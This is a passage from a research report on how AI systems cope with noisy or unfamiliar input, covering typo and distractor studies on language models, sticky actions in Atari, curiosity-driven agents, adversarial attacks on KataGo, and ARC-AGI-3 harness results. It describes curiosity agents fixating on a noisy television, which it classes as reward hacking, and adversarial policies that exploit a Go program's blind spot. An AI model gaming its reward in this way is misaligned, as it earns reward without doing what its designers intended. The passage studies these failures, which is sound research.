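Even a low error rate damages many words. If each character has a 5% chance of being changed by noise, a five-letter word has a 0.95⁵, or 77%, chance of containing no errors, so about 23% of such words contain at least one. In a question of twenty such words, four or five will typically be wrong, and the chance that all twenty are correct is about 0.6%.

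To test whether tokenization made typos more harmful, Tao and colleagues trained four models in the same way to judge how similar two sentences are. Three used ordinary tokens. The fourth, CANINE, processed text as individual characters, so a typo could not break its words into unfamiliar pieces. With 10% of characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its score and the others kept 49 to 55%. All four did about equally well when words were deleted instead. Tokenization evidently explains only part of the damage from typos, since CANINE also lost 30% of its score.

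Large language models can cope well with broken words. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) split every word in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, into single characters without adding any noise. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, fell from 95.6% to 93.0%, but that of the smallest model in the same family, which has 0.6 billion, fell from 58.9% to 24.0%.

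The researchers then inserted invisible characters after every visible one to stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot. Students can't see the extra characters, but the model receives them. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 57.5% with one inserted after each visible character, and to 2.2% with three. DeepSeek-Reasoner fell from 94.4% to 88.5% with one, and still answered 70.6% correctly with three, when three quarters of the characters were noise.

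One odd result supports the token explanation. Inserting a single letter A after each character reduced Qwen3-30B's score to 3.2%, lower than when two were inserted. The tokenizer had often merged the single A with a neighbouring letter, so the original letter no longer had its own token. When Zhuo and colleagues made the tokenizer keep every character separate, one A did less damage than two, as expected.

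### How much accuracy typos cost

Few people add a stray character after every letter, so tests with milder errors better reflect ordinary use. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests of science, logic, maths and general knowledge. Word-level changes included typos, extra spaces, split or merged words, and missing small words such as "the". Other changes paraphrased the question or padded its start and end with stray spaces, quotation marks or blank lines.

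For each group of changes, the table shows the largest drop that any one change caused, in percentage points, averaged over the six tests. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 0.6 |
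| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Padding, which leaves every word intact, severely hurt the smaller models but barely affected the two commercial ones. Typos and other word-level changes hurt every model by a similar amount. Two changes at once could hurt far more than one, lowering Qwen3 8B's accuracy on one test by up to about 45%.

Reasoning in steps before answering gave only limited protection against these changes. With Claude Opus 4.5, it reduced the average loss caused by three word-level changes from 2.79 to 2.38 points. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-4o on 100 maths problems. Step-by-step answers raised its accuracy on clean problems from 42% to 90%, but swapping letters in the problems lowered it to 70%.

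An average drop can hide many changed answers, since some go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Romanou and colleagues therefore split the variation in a model's results into two parts. Let Y be 1 if the model answers a particular version of a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Then

Var(Y) = variance between the questions' average scores + average variance within each question

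and a model's brittleness is the second part's share of the total. Suppose a test has two questions, each in four versions. A model gets the first right every time and the second right twice. The average scores are 1 and 0.5, which gives a variance between questions of 0.0625. The variance within a question is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second, or 0.125 on average. Brittleness is 0.125 / 0.1875, or 67%.

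On the real tests, wording accounted for roughly half of the variation in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. A large share can reflect only a few changed answers when a model gets nearly everything right, because its total variation is small.

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) compared 41 small open-weight models and found much larger differences between them. For each of 500 requests to a voice assistant, such as setting an alarm, the models had to choose the purpose from 60 labels. Among the 28 models that got more than 30% of the clean requests right, typos lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 25.9 points. Swapping neighbouring words lowered it by 2.2 points on average, and removing punctuation made almost no difference.

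Changing everything to lower case produced a loss of exactly 0.0 points for all 28 models. This uniformity suggests that the requests were already in lower case, so the result is probably weak evidence about the effect of capital letters. The model that lost 25.9 points was built to reason before answering, but the test allowed it only 20 tokens of output, which may have increased its loss.

### How damage grows with the error rate

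Tao and colleagues measured the effect of noise at 13 levels. They did not score answers. They compared the probabilities a language model gave to the next token after clean text with those it gave after the noisy version. If ε is the share of characters or words that the noise affects, the agreement between the two roughly follows

agreement = A × e^(−kε) + (1 − A)

Here A sets how much agreement the model can eventually lose, and k sets how quickly agreement falls. The curve is steepest at ε = 0, so the first few errors reduce agreement the most per error.

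The same curve fits the sentence-similarity models, for which A is about 1 and the agreement is the share of the original score that remains. When the noise deleted words, k was about 1.5 for all nine of these models. At ε = 0.3 the formula gives e^(−0.45), or 64%, and the measured scores were 63 to 65% of the originals. When the noise changed characters, k ranged from 5.7 to 8.7, and changing 10% of characters reduced scores to between 51% and 63% of the originals.

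The 18 language models, which ranged from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, showed a milder version of the same difference. They responded almost identically to missing words but varied more in their responses to wrong characters. This helps explain why a developer can't assume that one model's resistance to typos will carry over to another with a different tokenizer.

A model is sometimes right to change its predicted next token, for example when the noise deletes "not" from a sentence. The curves therefore show how sensitive the models are to noise, which is only loosely related to how many more questions they would get wrong.

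### Whether larger or more accurate models are safer

Some results suggest that larger models handle noise better. Zhuo and colleagues found that, within the same family, larger models consistently coped better with inserted characters. Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Text*, trained models to find events such as disasters and crimes in Bangla news, then tested them on automatic speech transcripts and text with simulated typing errors. The noise lowered scores by an average of 6.4 points for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 2.7 points for one with 8 billion.

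That second result depends on the prompt. In the comparison above, the prompt defined each type of event. Without the definitions, the smaller Llama lost 4.9 points and the larger one 6.9, so the larger model's advantage reversed. Larger models of an older design, which label each word instead of generating text, were not more robust either. The large version of BanglaBERT lost 14.6 points and the base version 13.3.

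Romanou and colleagues argue against relying on scale, and their word-level results mostly support this. The loss fell from 9.4 to 7.1 points when Llama 3.1 grew from 8 to 70 billion parameters, and from 9.3 to 7.5 when Qwen3 grew from 4 to 32 billion. Making a model about eight times larger removed only a fifth to a quarter of the loss. GPT-5, presumably much larger than any of these, lost as many points as the smallest when it had little chance to reason.

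Comparing models by the points they lose to noise may make weak models look more robust than they are. On a test with four options per question, guessing scores 25%. A model that scores 35% on clean questions can lose only 10 points before it reaches that level, while a model that scores 90% can lose 65. If both lose the same number of points, the stronger model could therefore have kept much more of its ability.

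High accuracy on clean text does not reliably predict high accuracy on noisy text. In Ganesh and colleagues' tests, Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the best score on clean requests, 71.8%, but its score fell 11.7 points when the requests contained typos. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 62.4% and fell 1.3 points. With typos, the two models scored within about a point of each other, so the nine-point lead on clean requests disappeared.

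These findings are easier to reconcile if model size helps mainly when text is severely damaged. Large models can interpret text broken into single characters, and small ones can't. With a few ordinary typos, even small models can interpret most of the question, so a larger model has less to gain, and differences in training and tokenizers can outweigh size.

### Chance, changed meanings and human readers

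Part of any measured drop may be due to chance. A model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, and another set of random typos might change different words. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so they treat their brittleness scores as upper limits on the effect of wording. Ganesh and colleagues used only one set of random typos. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's loss of 1.3 points is six or seven requests out of 500, and another set could easily have produced a larger loss.

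Reporting only the worst change in each group also inflates the drops. If five harmless changes each moved a score up or down at random, with a standard deviation of one point, the largest drop among them would average about 1.2 points. This could account for much of GPT-5's 0.8-point drop from padding, but not Llama 3.1 8B's 21.6-point drop.

Changes that alter a question's correct answer seem to be a minor issue for *Brittlebench*. A typo can turn one number into another, and losing a small word can reverse a sentence's meaning. To check for this, a language model judged 100 examples of each change on each test, and three experts judged smaller samples of the riskiest changes. In 99.8% of the cases judged, the question still contained all the crucial information. Lost information in the other 0.2% could hardly explain a drop of several points.

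People also find damaged text harder to read. In 2006, Keith Rayner and three colleagues timed people reading sentences with jumbled letters. Most readers could still understand the sentences, but reading slowed by roughly a tenth when the jumbled letters were inside the words and by more than a third when the jumbling included the first letters.

That makes it hard to say how much of the models' loss reflects a weakness that people don't share. Romanou and colleagues had experts check whether the questions were still answerable, but they did not score people on them. A fair comparison would also have to account for time, because a person can stop and reread a word, while a model that must answer with a single letter can't do anything similar. Step-by-step reasoning lets a model do more work before it answers, so the small benefit it gave Claude Opus 4.5 is more informative than GPT-5's large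 loss with minimal reasoning.

### Irrelevant words and sentences

Readable but irrelevant words can lower a model's accuracy even though they leave the original tokens intact. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) added one word to the end of each of 900 questions, either polite, insulting or random, such as "banana". Random words lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy from 64.7% to 60.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 59.1% to 45.9%. Polite words barely affected either model. Strong insults reduced GPT-5-nano's accuracy by 4% of its original value and Gemini's by 21%, slightly less than random words did.

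Most of this effect seems to come from the test's format. Every model had to answer with exactly one token, even on maths problems, so it could not show its working or comment on the odd word first. When Shimgekar and colleagues let the models answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. The results matter for software that requires one-word answers, but they are weak evidence that a stray word such as "banana" would mislead a chatbot.

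The researchers also looked inside three small open-weight models, using a method that estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an answer. On one test, random words raised the average activity of the features most sensitive to wording by 155%. The researchers had selected those features because their activity varied between versions, so the increase explains little about the wrong answers.

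Irrelevant sentences cause a different problem, because a model may use them in its answer. In 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to school maths problems and found that the language models of the time solved far fewer of them. Telling the models that they could ignore irrelevant information helped, and so did taking the most common answer from several attempts.

In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues tested models on maths word problems with irrelevant details that were easier to mistake for part of the calculation. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On such problems, accuracy fell by up to about 65% in the weakest models and by 17.5% in o1-preview,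 an early reasoning model.

The errors seem to come from a shortcut. In most school problems every number matters, so a model can do well by finding an operation for each one, and a phrase such as "but five of them" often comes before a subtraction. Pupils learn the same habit from these problems, and some would probably wonder whether the small kiwis counted. But the question is only how many kiwis Oliver has, so a careful reader would include the small ones.

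Irrelevant details harm reasoning models less than other models, but they still lower accuracy. *DAGGER* (2026) tested models on maths problems in Bangla with distracting details. On one set, accuracy fell from 53.7% to 13.0% for Qwen 2.5 3B, which worked through the steps but was not a specialised reasoning model. Reasoning models did much better overall but lost 14.2 to 19.9 points, and they used about five times as many tokens. The most harmful details gave quantities for another person or object closely related to the one in the question.

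*BanglaMATH* (2025) also found that one irrelevant number, included naturally in a school math problem, often led both models it tested to a wrong answer. Results in Bangla may overstate the weakness in English, because models have trained on far more English text. The best model in *DAGGER* had only 8 billion parameters, so a leading model from 2026 may well lose much less accuracy.

Irrelevant text does not always lower accuracy. Zhuo and colleagues put background passages of different lengths before their maths problems. The passages gave context but nothing useful for solving the problems, and even the longest left Qwen3-30B's accuracy almost unchanged, at 96.1% compared with 95.6%. The contrast with the kiwis suggests that irrelevant details do harm when they look as if they belong in the calculation.

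Background text did much more harm when the input was also noisy. When an invisible character followed each visible one, Qwen3-30B with reasoning switched off solved 43.4% of the problems without a background passage and 5.2% with the longest one. Without the invisible characters, it solved over 93% with or without that passage. Testing noise and irrelevant text separately can miss a serious failure.

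### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

Training teaches a language model which words are likely to follow others. This helps it repair typos, since "apple" is far more likely than "apepl", but it can also lead the model to replace a correct but unusual answer with a more familiar wrong one.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by McCoy and colleagues, tested whether GPT-4 decodes unlikely sentences as well as likely ones. The test used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "that" becomes "gung", and another 13 places bring it back. A program that follows this rule works equally well on any message. GPT-4 got 51% of messages right when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

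The mistakes were often fluent English. One coded sentence contained the phrase "our way of thanking", where "thinking" would be much more natural. Other attempts drifted towards well-known sayings, such as "We are what we repeatedly do." Wrong answers were further from the correct text when the cipher used a shift that is rare on the web. Some answers included words from the instructions, such as "decryption", that had nothing to do with the message.

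The effect of likely words can be written as a product of odds. To choose between two readings of a text, a reader who weighs the evidence correctly uses

final odds = odds from the letters × odds from ordinary language

Suppose the model is somewhat unsure how to decode the letters, so they favour "thanking" over "thinking" by only 20 to 1, while ordinary language favours "thinking" by 100 to 1. The final odds are then 5 to 1 for "thinking". These invented figures show that the mistake can be a reasonable guess for a reader unsure of the letters. The avoidable fault is failing to apply the cipher rule reliably, because a reader who applied it with care would have much stronger evidence from the letters, say 10,000 to 1, and would choose "thanking".

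Reasoning in steps strengthens the evidence from the letters, but models still decode likely answers more accurately than unlikely ones. In 2024 Akshara Prabhakar, Thomas Griffiths and McCoy had GPT-4 decode messages step by step, and its accuracy varied from 26% to 70% depending on how likely the answer was. McCoy and colleagues then repeated the cipher test with o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length. o1 got 92% right on the most likely sentences and 47% on the least likely. The lower figure was close to GPT-4's original score on likely sentences.

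Newer reasoning models may have narrowed that gap further. A model that can run code can also avoid the problem by writing a short decoding program, because the program works equally well on common and uncommon sentences.

There are signs of a similar dependence outside ciphers. Shimgekar and colleagues found that models were less accurate on questions with rarer answers in all three of their tests. The link was strongest for elementary science questions. This is only a correlation, and questions with rare answers may simply be harder. The cipher experiment is better evidence because the rule for finding the answer stayed the same.

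### Warning signs and repairs

When a model can't process part of a question, its answer could mention the problem or its confidence could fall. Shimgekar and colleagues found some sign of lower confidence in open-weight models, whose predictions became slightly more uncertain as the added words became more insulting. But when Zhuo and colleagues split words into single characters, the models' written reasoning did not mention that anything was unusual.

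Confidence scores are also unreliable in some models before any noise is added. Ganesh and colleagues measured the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy on clean requests. The gap was 6.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 33.5 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the model with the highest accuracy. They did not test whether typos lowered confidence, which a fallback based on confidence would depend on.

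Asking the model to clean up the text first can help. With an invisible character after each visible one and reasoning switched off, telling Qwen3-30B to remove the noise raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and including a worked example raised it to 78.8%. The model usually wrote out whole words instead of copying letters one by one, which Zhuo and colleagues take as a sign that it had recovered much of the meaning before it began to write.

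Training on noisy text also works, but the benefit may not extend to other kinds of noise. Sijan and colleagues added speech transcripts to the training data for the large version of BanglaBERT. The model had been losing 10.6 points on new transcripts and now lost none, but its loss on typing errors fell only from 18.7 points to 16.4. The image networks that trained on one kind of noise and failed on another had much the same problem.

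A spelling corrector can fix many typos before the text reaches the model, without retraining the model. Tao and colleagues expect this to help most in search systems that compare sentences, because wrong characters harm those systems more than they harm language models. But a corrector favours common words, so it may replace an unusual name that was spelled correctly.

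## Game-playing agents when the game or the opponent turns strange

An agent is a program that takes a series of actions, each of which affects what it meets next, whereas an image classifier gives one answer and stops. One unlucky move can therefore put an agent in a situation its training didn't cover. Most game-playing agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives a numerical reward such as points, and adjusts itself to collect more. Games suit this research because the score is exact and the experimenter controls the amount of chance.

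### Memorised moves in Atari games

The Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, had no source of randomness. Researchers test agents on its games through the Arcade Learning Environment, and for years every game in it began in the same state and gave the same result for the same joystick moves. An agent could therefore score well without using the screen, by replaying a sequence of moves that had worked before. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, set out to show how well an agent could score this way.

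An agent called the Brute keeps a tree of every sequence of moves it has tried. It follows the best sequence so far and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. Because the game never varied, the Brute could learn exactly what a move led to by trying it once. In one evaluation, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

The researchers then added a rule called sticky actions. At every frame, there is a 25% chance that the game ignores the agent's new choice and repeats the last action it carried out. An agent that keeps pressing left is unaffected. When it switches from left to right, the change arrives at least one frame late in a quarter of cases and at least three frames late in about 1.6%. A frame lasts a sixtieth of a second, so a human player would hardly notice. The delays disrupt a memorised sequence much more. If it contains 20 changes of action,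 the chance that all of them arrive on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

The table gives average scores after 50 million frames of play, with and without sticky actions. DQN is the deep network that in 2015 became the first to match people on a large share of Atari games.

| Game | Brute, ordinary | Brute, sticky | DQN, ordinary | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
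| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

On Asterix, the Brute's score fell from twice DQN's to a tenth of DQN's. DQN's own scores fell by at most 11% and rose slightly on two games. A simpler learning method with hand-designed features lost between 1% and 19%. The Brute replays moves, which works perfectly as long as the test repeats the same game, and this reliance on replay was not visible in the ordinary scores.

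All the agents trained from scratch with sticky actions, so they faced no distribution shift, and the Brute had 50 million frames to adapt. It couldn't, because a delayed move usually put it in a history that its tree did not contain. DQN instead chooses its move from the last few frames, which look much the same when a character is one pixel to the left of its usual place.

The kind of randomness matters too. Some researchers had tried starting each game with a random number of idle moves, or from a position that a human player had reached. Machado and colleagues point out that everything after the start remains deterministic, so agents like the Brute still do well. Replacing some of the agent's moves with random ones stops agents that memorise moves, but it can also ruin good play. In Q\*bert, for example, one wrong hop sends the character off the edge of a pyramid. With sticky actions,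 a careful player can stop pressing early, so that the old move probably stops repeating before it does any harm.

### The noisy television

Many games give points so rarely that an agent moving at random may never earn any. One remedy is to pay the agent for reaching places it can't yet predict. The agent carries a predictor f, which takes the current observation x and the action a and predicts the next observation x′. The extra reward is the size of the mistake:

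reward = | x′ − f(x, a) |²

where the bars mean that one squares the difference in each number and adds up the squares. The predictor trains on whatever the agent sees. In a familiar room the error shrinks and the reward dries up, so the agent does better to go elsewhere.

Now put a television in the room that shows a new random picture at every step. On average, the reward for watching it splits into two parts:

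average reward = | m − f(x, a) |² + V

Here m is the conditional mean, the average of the pictures that might come next, and V is how much those pictures vary around it. Training moves the prediction towards m and the first part towards zero, but it cannot lower V, which is irreducible uncertainty. Once the agent has learned the rest of the building, only the television still gives it reward. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classes this as reward hacking, which means collecting the reward without doing what the designer meant it to encourage.

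*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests agents on a 30-by-30 grid. Half of the grid shows 200 fresh coin flips on every visit, and the other half is predictable. The best guess for a coin flip coded as 0 or 1 is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5. The squared errors therefore add up to 200 × 0.25, or 50, and the typical error is √50, or about 7.07. After 35,000 steps, an agent rewarded for prediction error still had an average error of 7.11 on the predictable half, so it had apparently learned almost nothing there. Another agent was rewarded for reducing its error, an idea that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. Coin flips offer no such reductions, and this agent's error on the predictable half fell to 2.94.

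Burda and colleagues, in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), put a noisy television in a three-dimensional maze with a reward at the end. One version of their agent had some protection because its predictor used a compressed description of the agent's view that kept mainly what the agent's actions affect. This description should leave out a screen that flickers by itself. But the experimenters gave the agent a remote control, as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains. The images on the screen were still random, but they now changed when the agent pressed a button, so the description included them. The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents consistently reached the goal when the experiment ran long enough.

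Burda and colleagues note that the agent can fall into the same trap without true randomness if its predictor is too simple or sees only part of what is going on. A complicated machine that runs on fixed rules would hold the agent's attention just as well as a random screen if the predictor were too small to learn the rules.

Later that year, Burda and three other colleagues published a fix that changes what the agent has to predict. They take a network g with random settings and never train it. A second network h learns to reproduce g's output for whatever picture the agent is looking at, and the reward is

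reward = | g(x) − h(x) |²

For any given picture, g always returns the same numbers, so V is zero and h can in principle reduce the error to zero. The reward is then high for unfamiliar pictures and low for familiar ones. An agent using this method beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which DQN had scored almost nothing. The researchers also tested the older kind of curiosity on that game with sticky actions, which had the same effect on the agent as a television. The agent kept crossing between two rooms, because a possible delay made it impossible to predict which room the next frame would show.

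The fix works less well if the images never repeat. *BAMDP Shaping* describes a screen that shows an endless series of new images, which could keep a novelty-seeking agent watching forever. Whether real static has the same effect depends on how well h generalizes from one burst of static to the next.

Another approach is to pay only for changes in the error. If the errors at successive steps are e₁, e₂, …, eₙ, the total payment is

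(e₂ − e₁) + (e₃ − e₂) + … + (eₙ − eₙ₋₁) = eₙ − e₁

The agent gains reward when it turns towards the television and loses the same amount when it turns away, so watching for an hour earns no more reward than watching for a moment. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs* takes the most direct approach by estimating V and subtracting it from the reward.

The trouble with the noisy television comes from the reward, which does not distinguish between uncertainty that more experience would remove and uncertainty that nothing would remove. The predictor's large error is a good sign of uncertainty, and I would not count it as a failure to see a pattern, because the static has none.

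### Opponents trained against a Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program plays Go so poorly that weak amateurs can beat it, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

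The researchers' first successful opponent against KataGo relied on a scoring technicality. Under the rules common in computer Go, an area doesn't count as a player's if enemy stones remain in it, even hopeless ones that human players would agree to remove. KataGo stopped playing too early and lost on the count. Many Go players felt, with some reason, that this was weak evidence of how well KataGo understood the game.

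In the later attack, which is harder to dismiss, the opponent places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's own stones form a closed ring. The opponent then surrounds the ring from outside. A human player can see that the ring is running out of empty points, but KataGo keeps playing elsewhere, still estimating a high chance of winning. By the time it responds, it is too late to save the ring, and losing such a large group usually means losing the game.

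One unconfirmed hypothesis is that the network estimates a group's safety by passing information between neighbouring points. This works along a chain of stones, but around a ring the same information can return to where it started, and the network may count the same empty points more than once. That would explain why the network handles a ring worse than any other large group.

The attack still won games when KataGo used up to ten million visits per move, where a visit is one position examined while searching possible continuations. Looking further ahead helps only if the program considers the right moves and evaluates the resulting positions correctly, and here it evaluated them incorrectly.

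Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, learned the attack from the recorded games and used it without a computer's help. In early 2023 newspapers reported that he had won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program. The program misjudges rings in general, and a person who knows this can steer a game towards one. Pelrine's wins make it unlikely that the weakness depends on an exact sequence of moves that only a machine could find.

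KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested how well that worked:

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

Both attackers still used rings, and the second one's was larger and more oblong than the original. The defence had some effect, since the win rates were well below the original 97% and the attackers had to find new shapes. In the same paper, freshly trained attackers also beat a version trained through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and one with a different network design. These results are from 2024, so today's KataGo may be harder to beat.

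This is a clear failure by the three questions from the start of the report. The rules of Go determine whether a ring can survive, people see the danger, and the program gave no useful warning. The comparison slightly favours people, though, because nobody can practise for millions of games against a human champion who never adapts. Anyone who could would probably find a few reliable traps.

### Deliberate attacks and bad luck

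The ring is very little evidence of how KataGo copes with random disturbance. KataGo beats opponents that play at random, and they would almost never build a ring. If the plan needs 30 suitable moves and a random player has a one-in-five chance of finding each, the whole plan comes up about once in 10²¹ games. Even if the real odds are much better, the attack requires deliberate play.

Random noise seldom exposes the weak spots of image networks either, but those lie very close to ordinary pictures, while the weak spot in Go is a large family of positions far from ordinary play. A tiny, exact change to an image can disappear when someone photographs the picture again. The ring attack therefore needs less precision, and a player can forget half its details and still win with it.

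The attack shows that a program can be superhuman on average and still fail badly in situations its training rarely covered. KataGo had played millions of games against itself and beaten every human opponent, but none of those games exposed the mistake because self-play rarely produced rings. Such positions seldom arise by chance in Go, so an opponent usually has to steer the game toward them. In other settings, such as a hospital during a pandemic, conditions can become unfamiliar without anyone intending it.

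### Randomness as training

Choosing moves at random can protect a player in matching pennies, but developers more often use randomness in training, to stop an agent from relying on details that will change. Machado and colleagues reprint an Atari experiment by Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone that compares an agent trained in the ordinary deterministic games with a version of the same agent trained with some random disturbance. The agent trained without randomness scored higher in the deterministic games, but it did much worse under several mild kinds of randomness, where the other version held up better.

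Robotics has more at stake, because robots often learn in a simulator and a simulator is never quite right. The usual method is to vary the simulator's settings from one practice run to the next. If s stands for the settings, such as friction, weight and delays, the training looks for the behaviour with the highest

average over s of [ expected reward with settings s ]

A behaviour that works only at one exact friction value gets a poor average score, while one that works across the whole range has a fair chance of working on the real robot, whose friction hopefully falls within that range.

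In 2018 a team at OpenAI trained a simulated robotic hand to turn a block in its fingers while varying the sizes and weights of objects, friction, motor strength, delays and sensor noise. They then ran the trained system on a real hand. In each of ten attempts, the hand had to turn the block to one target after another, up to 50, without dropping it or getting stuck.

| Training in the simulator | Median successes in a row | Mean |
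|---|---|---|
| All settings varied | 13 | 18.8 |
| Physical properties kept fixed | 2 | 3.5 |
| Nothing varied | 0 | 1.1 |

Ten attempts is a small number, and the fully trained hand's results ranged from 1 to 50, but the gap between the first and last rows is far too large to put down to luck. Training with variation took about 100 years of simulated practice, compared with about three when nothing varied. The network controlling the hand also had a memory, which let it adjust to that particular hand during an attempt.

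Varying the training conditions prepares an agent only for the kinds of variation its designers thought to include, much as image networks trained on one kind of noise could fail on another. KataGo's training had a related limit. Self-play programs add randomness to their moves so that games differ, which gave KataGo an enormous variety of positions but almost none containing rings of stones.

### New games without instructions

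All these agents practised the game they played. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, uses games the player has not seen before. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 135 environments and a study of 458 people. Each environment is a small turn-based puzzle on a grid, with several levels and no instructions. The player has to press buttons to find out what they do, work out what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it needs, so a player that tries everything scores poorly.

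People can solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3, though not every participant necessarily solved them all. When the test was released in March 2026, the best score from a leading AI model was 0.50%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another.

The difference lies in the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize defines a Standard harness, which is the same for every company and keeps only the model's written notes between turns, and a Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features designed by the model's developer. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and compress long histories. With the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it could do per turn. With the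 Provider Adapter harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting.

OpenAI had already complained about this in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when it kept its reasoning and could compress its history. The objection seems fair if the question is whether a model can learn a new game, since a person doesn't forget their train of thought after every move. ARC Prize replies that a truly general system should manage with its own notes, and that only a common harness allows a clean comparison between companies. The higher figure is more informative for judging whether models can cope with unfamiliar games, but the lower one is safer for tracking progress since March.

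The list of scores in ARC Prize's *Results* has since filled up at the top:

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5 | 7.78 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 | 30.16 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5 | 99.95 |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5 | 97.46 |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5 | 2.55 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 97.72 |
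| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 100.00 |

The list doesn't show which harness was used. GPT-6's figure matches its Provider Adapter result, so the other scores near 100% may come from that harness as well. ARC Prize runs each model only once, so differences of a point or two at the top mean little. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) calls GPT-6.2 the first model to reach 100% and adds that users were reporting faults in it.

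ARC-AGI-1, the foundation's first test, consists of static puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on it but 2.55% on the interactive games. Being good at the puzzles doesn't automatically make a model able to handle new games, and some new models still lacked that ability in November 2026.

Astra also needed less experience than people did. With the Provider Adapter harness, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The median includes only people who finished the level, which makes the comparison harder for Astra. Astra's notes were short lists of symbols that recorded where each object was, what it did and which moves had to follow.

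These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that learned models can't handle the unfamiliar. They are consistent with the earlier proof about two worlds with identical training data. That proof applies to a model that has to answer from its training alone, but a player in ARC-AGI-3 can press a button and see which of the two worlds it is in.

It is unclear how unfamiliar the games were to the models. The scored games are not public, but ARC Prize has to send them to the companies' servers. The companies agree not to keep them, though the foundation acknowledges that a little may leak over time. Leaks seem unlikely to explain a rise this large, and heavy practice on similar games is more plausible. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises that possibility for Opus 5's jump in July, which Anthropic had not explained. Opus 5 improved much less on a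 private set of puzzle games, and it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, when the puzzles combined their rules in a less familiar way. Such practice isn't cheating, but it would mean that the models had trained on this type of game, though not on these specific games. Opus 5 is well behind the models at the top of the list, so its result on the private test may not apply to them.

ARC Prize points out that its games are closed-ended and deterministic. The original Atari games were too, but here the player cannot memorise the games beforehand. Every surprise follows a rule that still holds on the next turn, and no one is trying to mislead the player. A high score is therefore good evidence of how a player handles new situations with fixed rules, but little evidence of how it handles noise or a hostile opponent.

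Sticky actions would be easy to add. A model that had noted "this button moves the block left" would sometimes see the block do something else, and would have to decide whether the rule was wrong or the button unreliable. Astra might cope quite well. In a separate trial where it could write code, it built a small program for one maze game that compared its predictions with what the game showed, and a player would discover the delay caused by sticky actions through that kind of check.

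## Pinball and other chaotic systems

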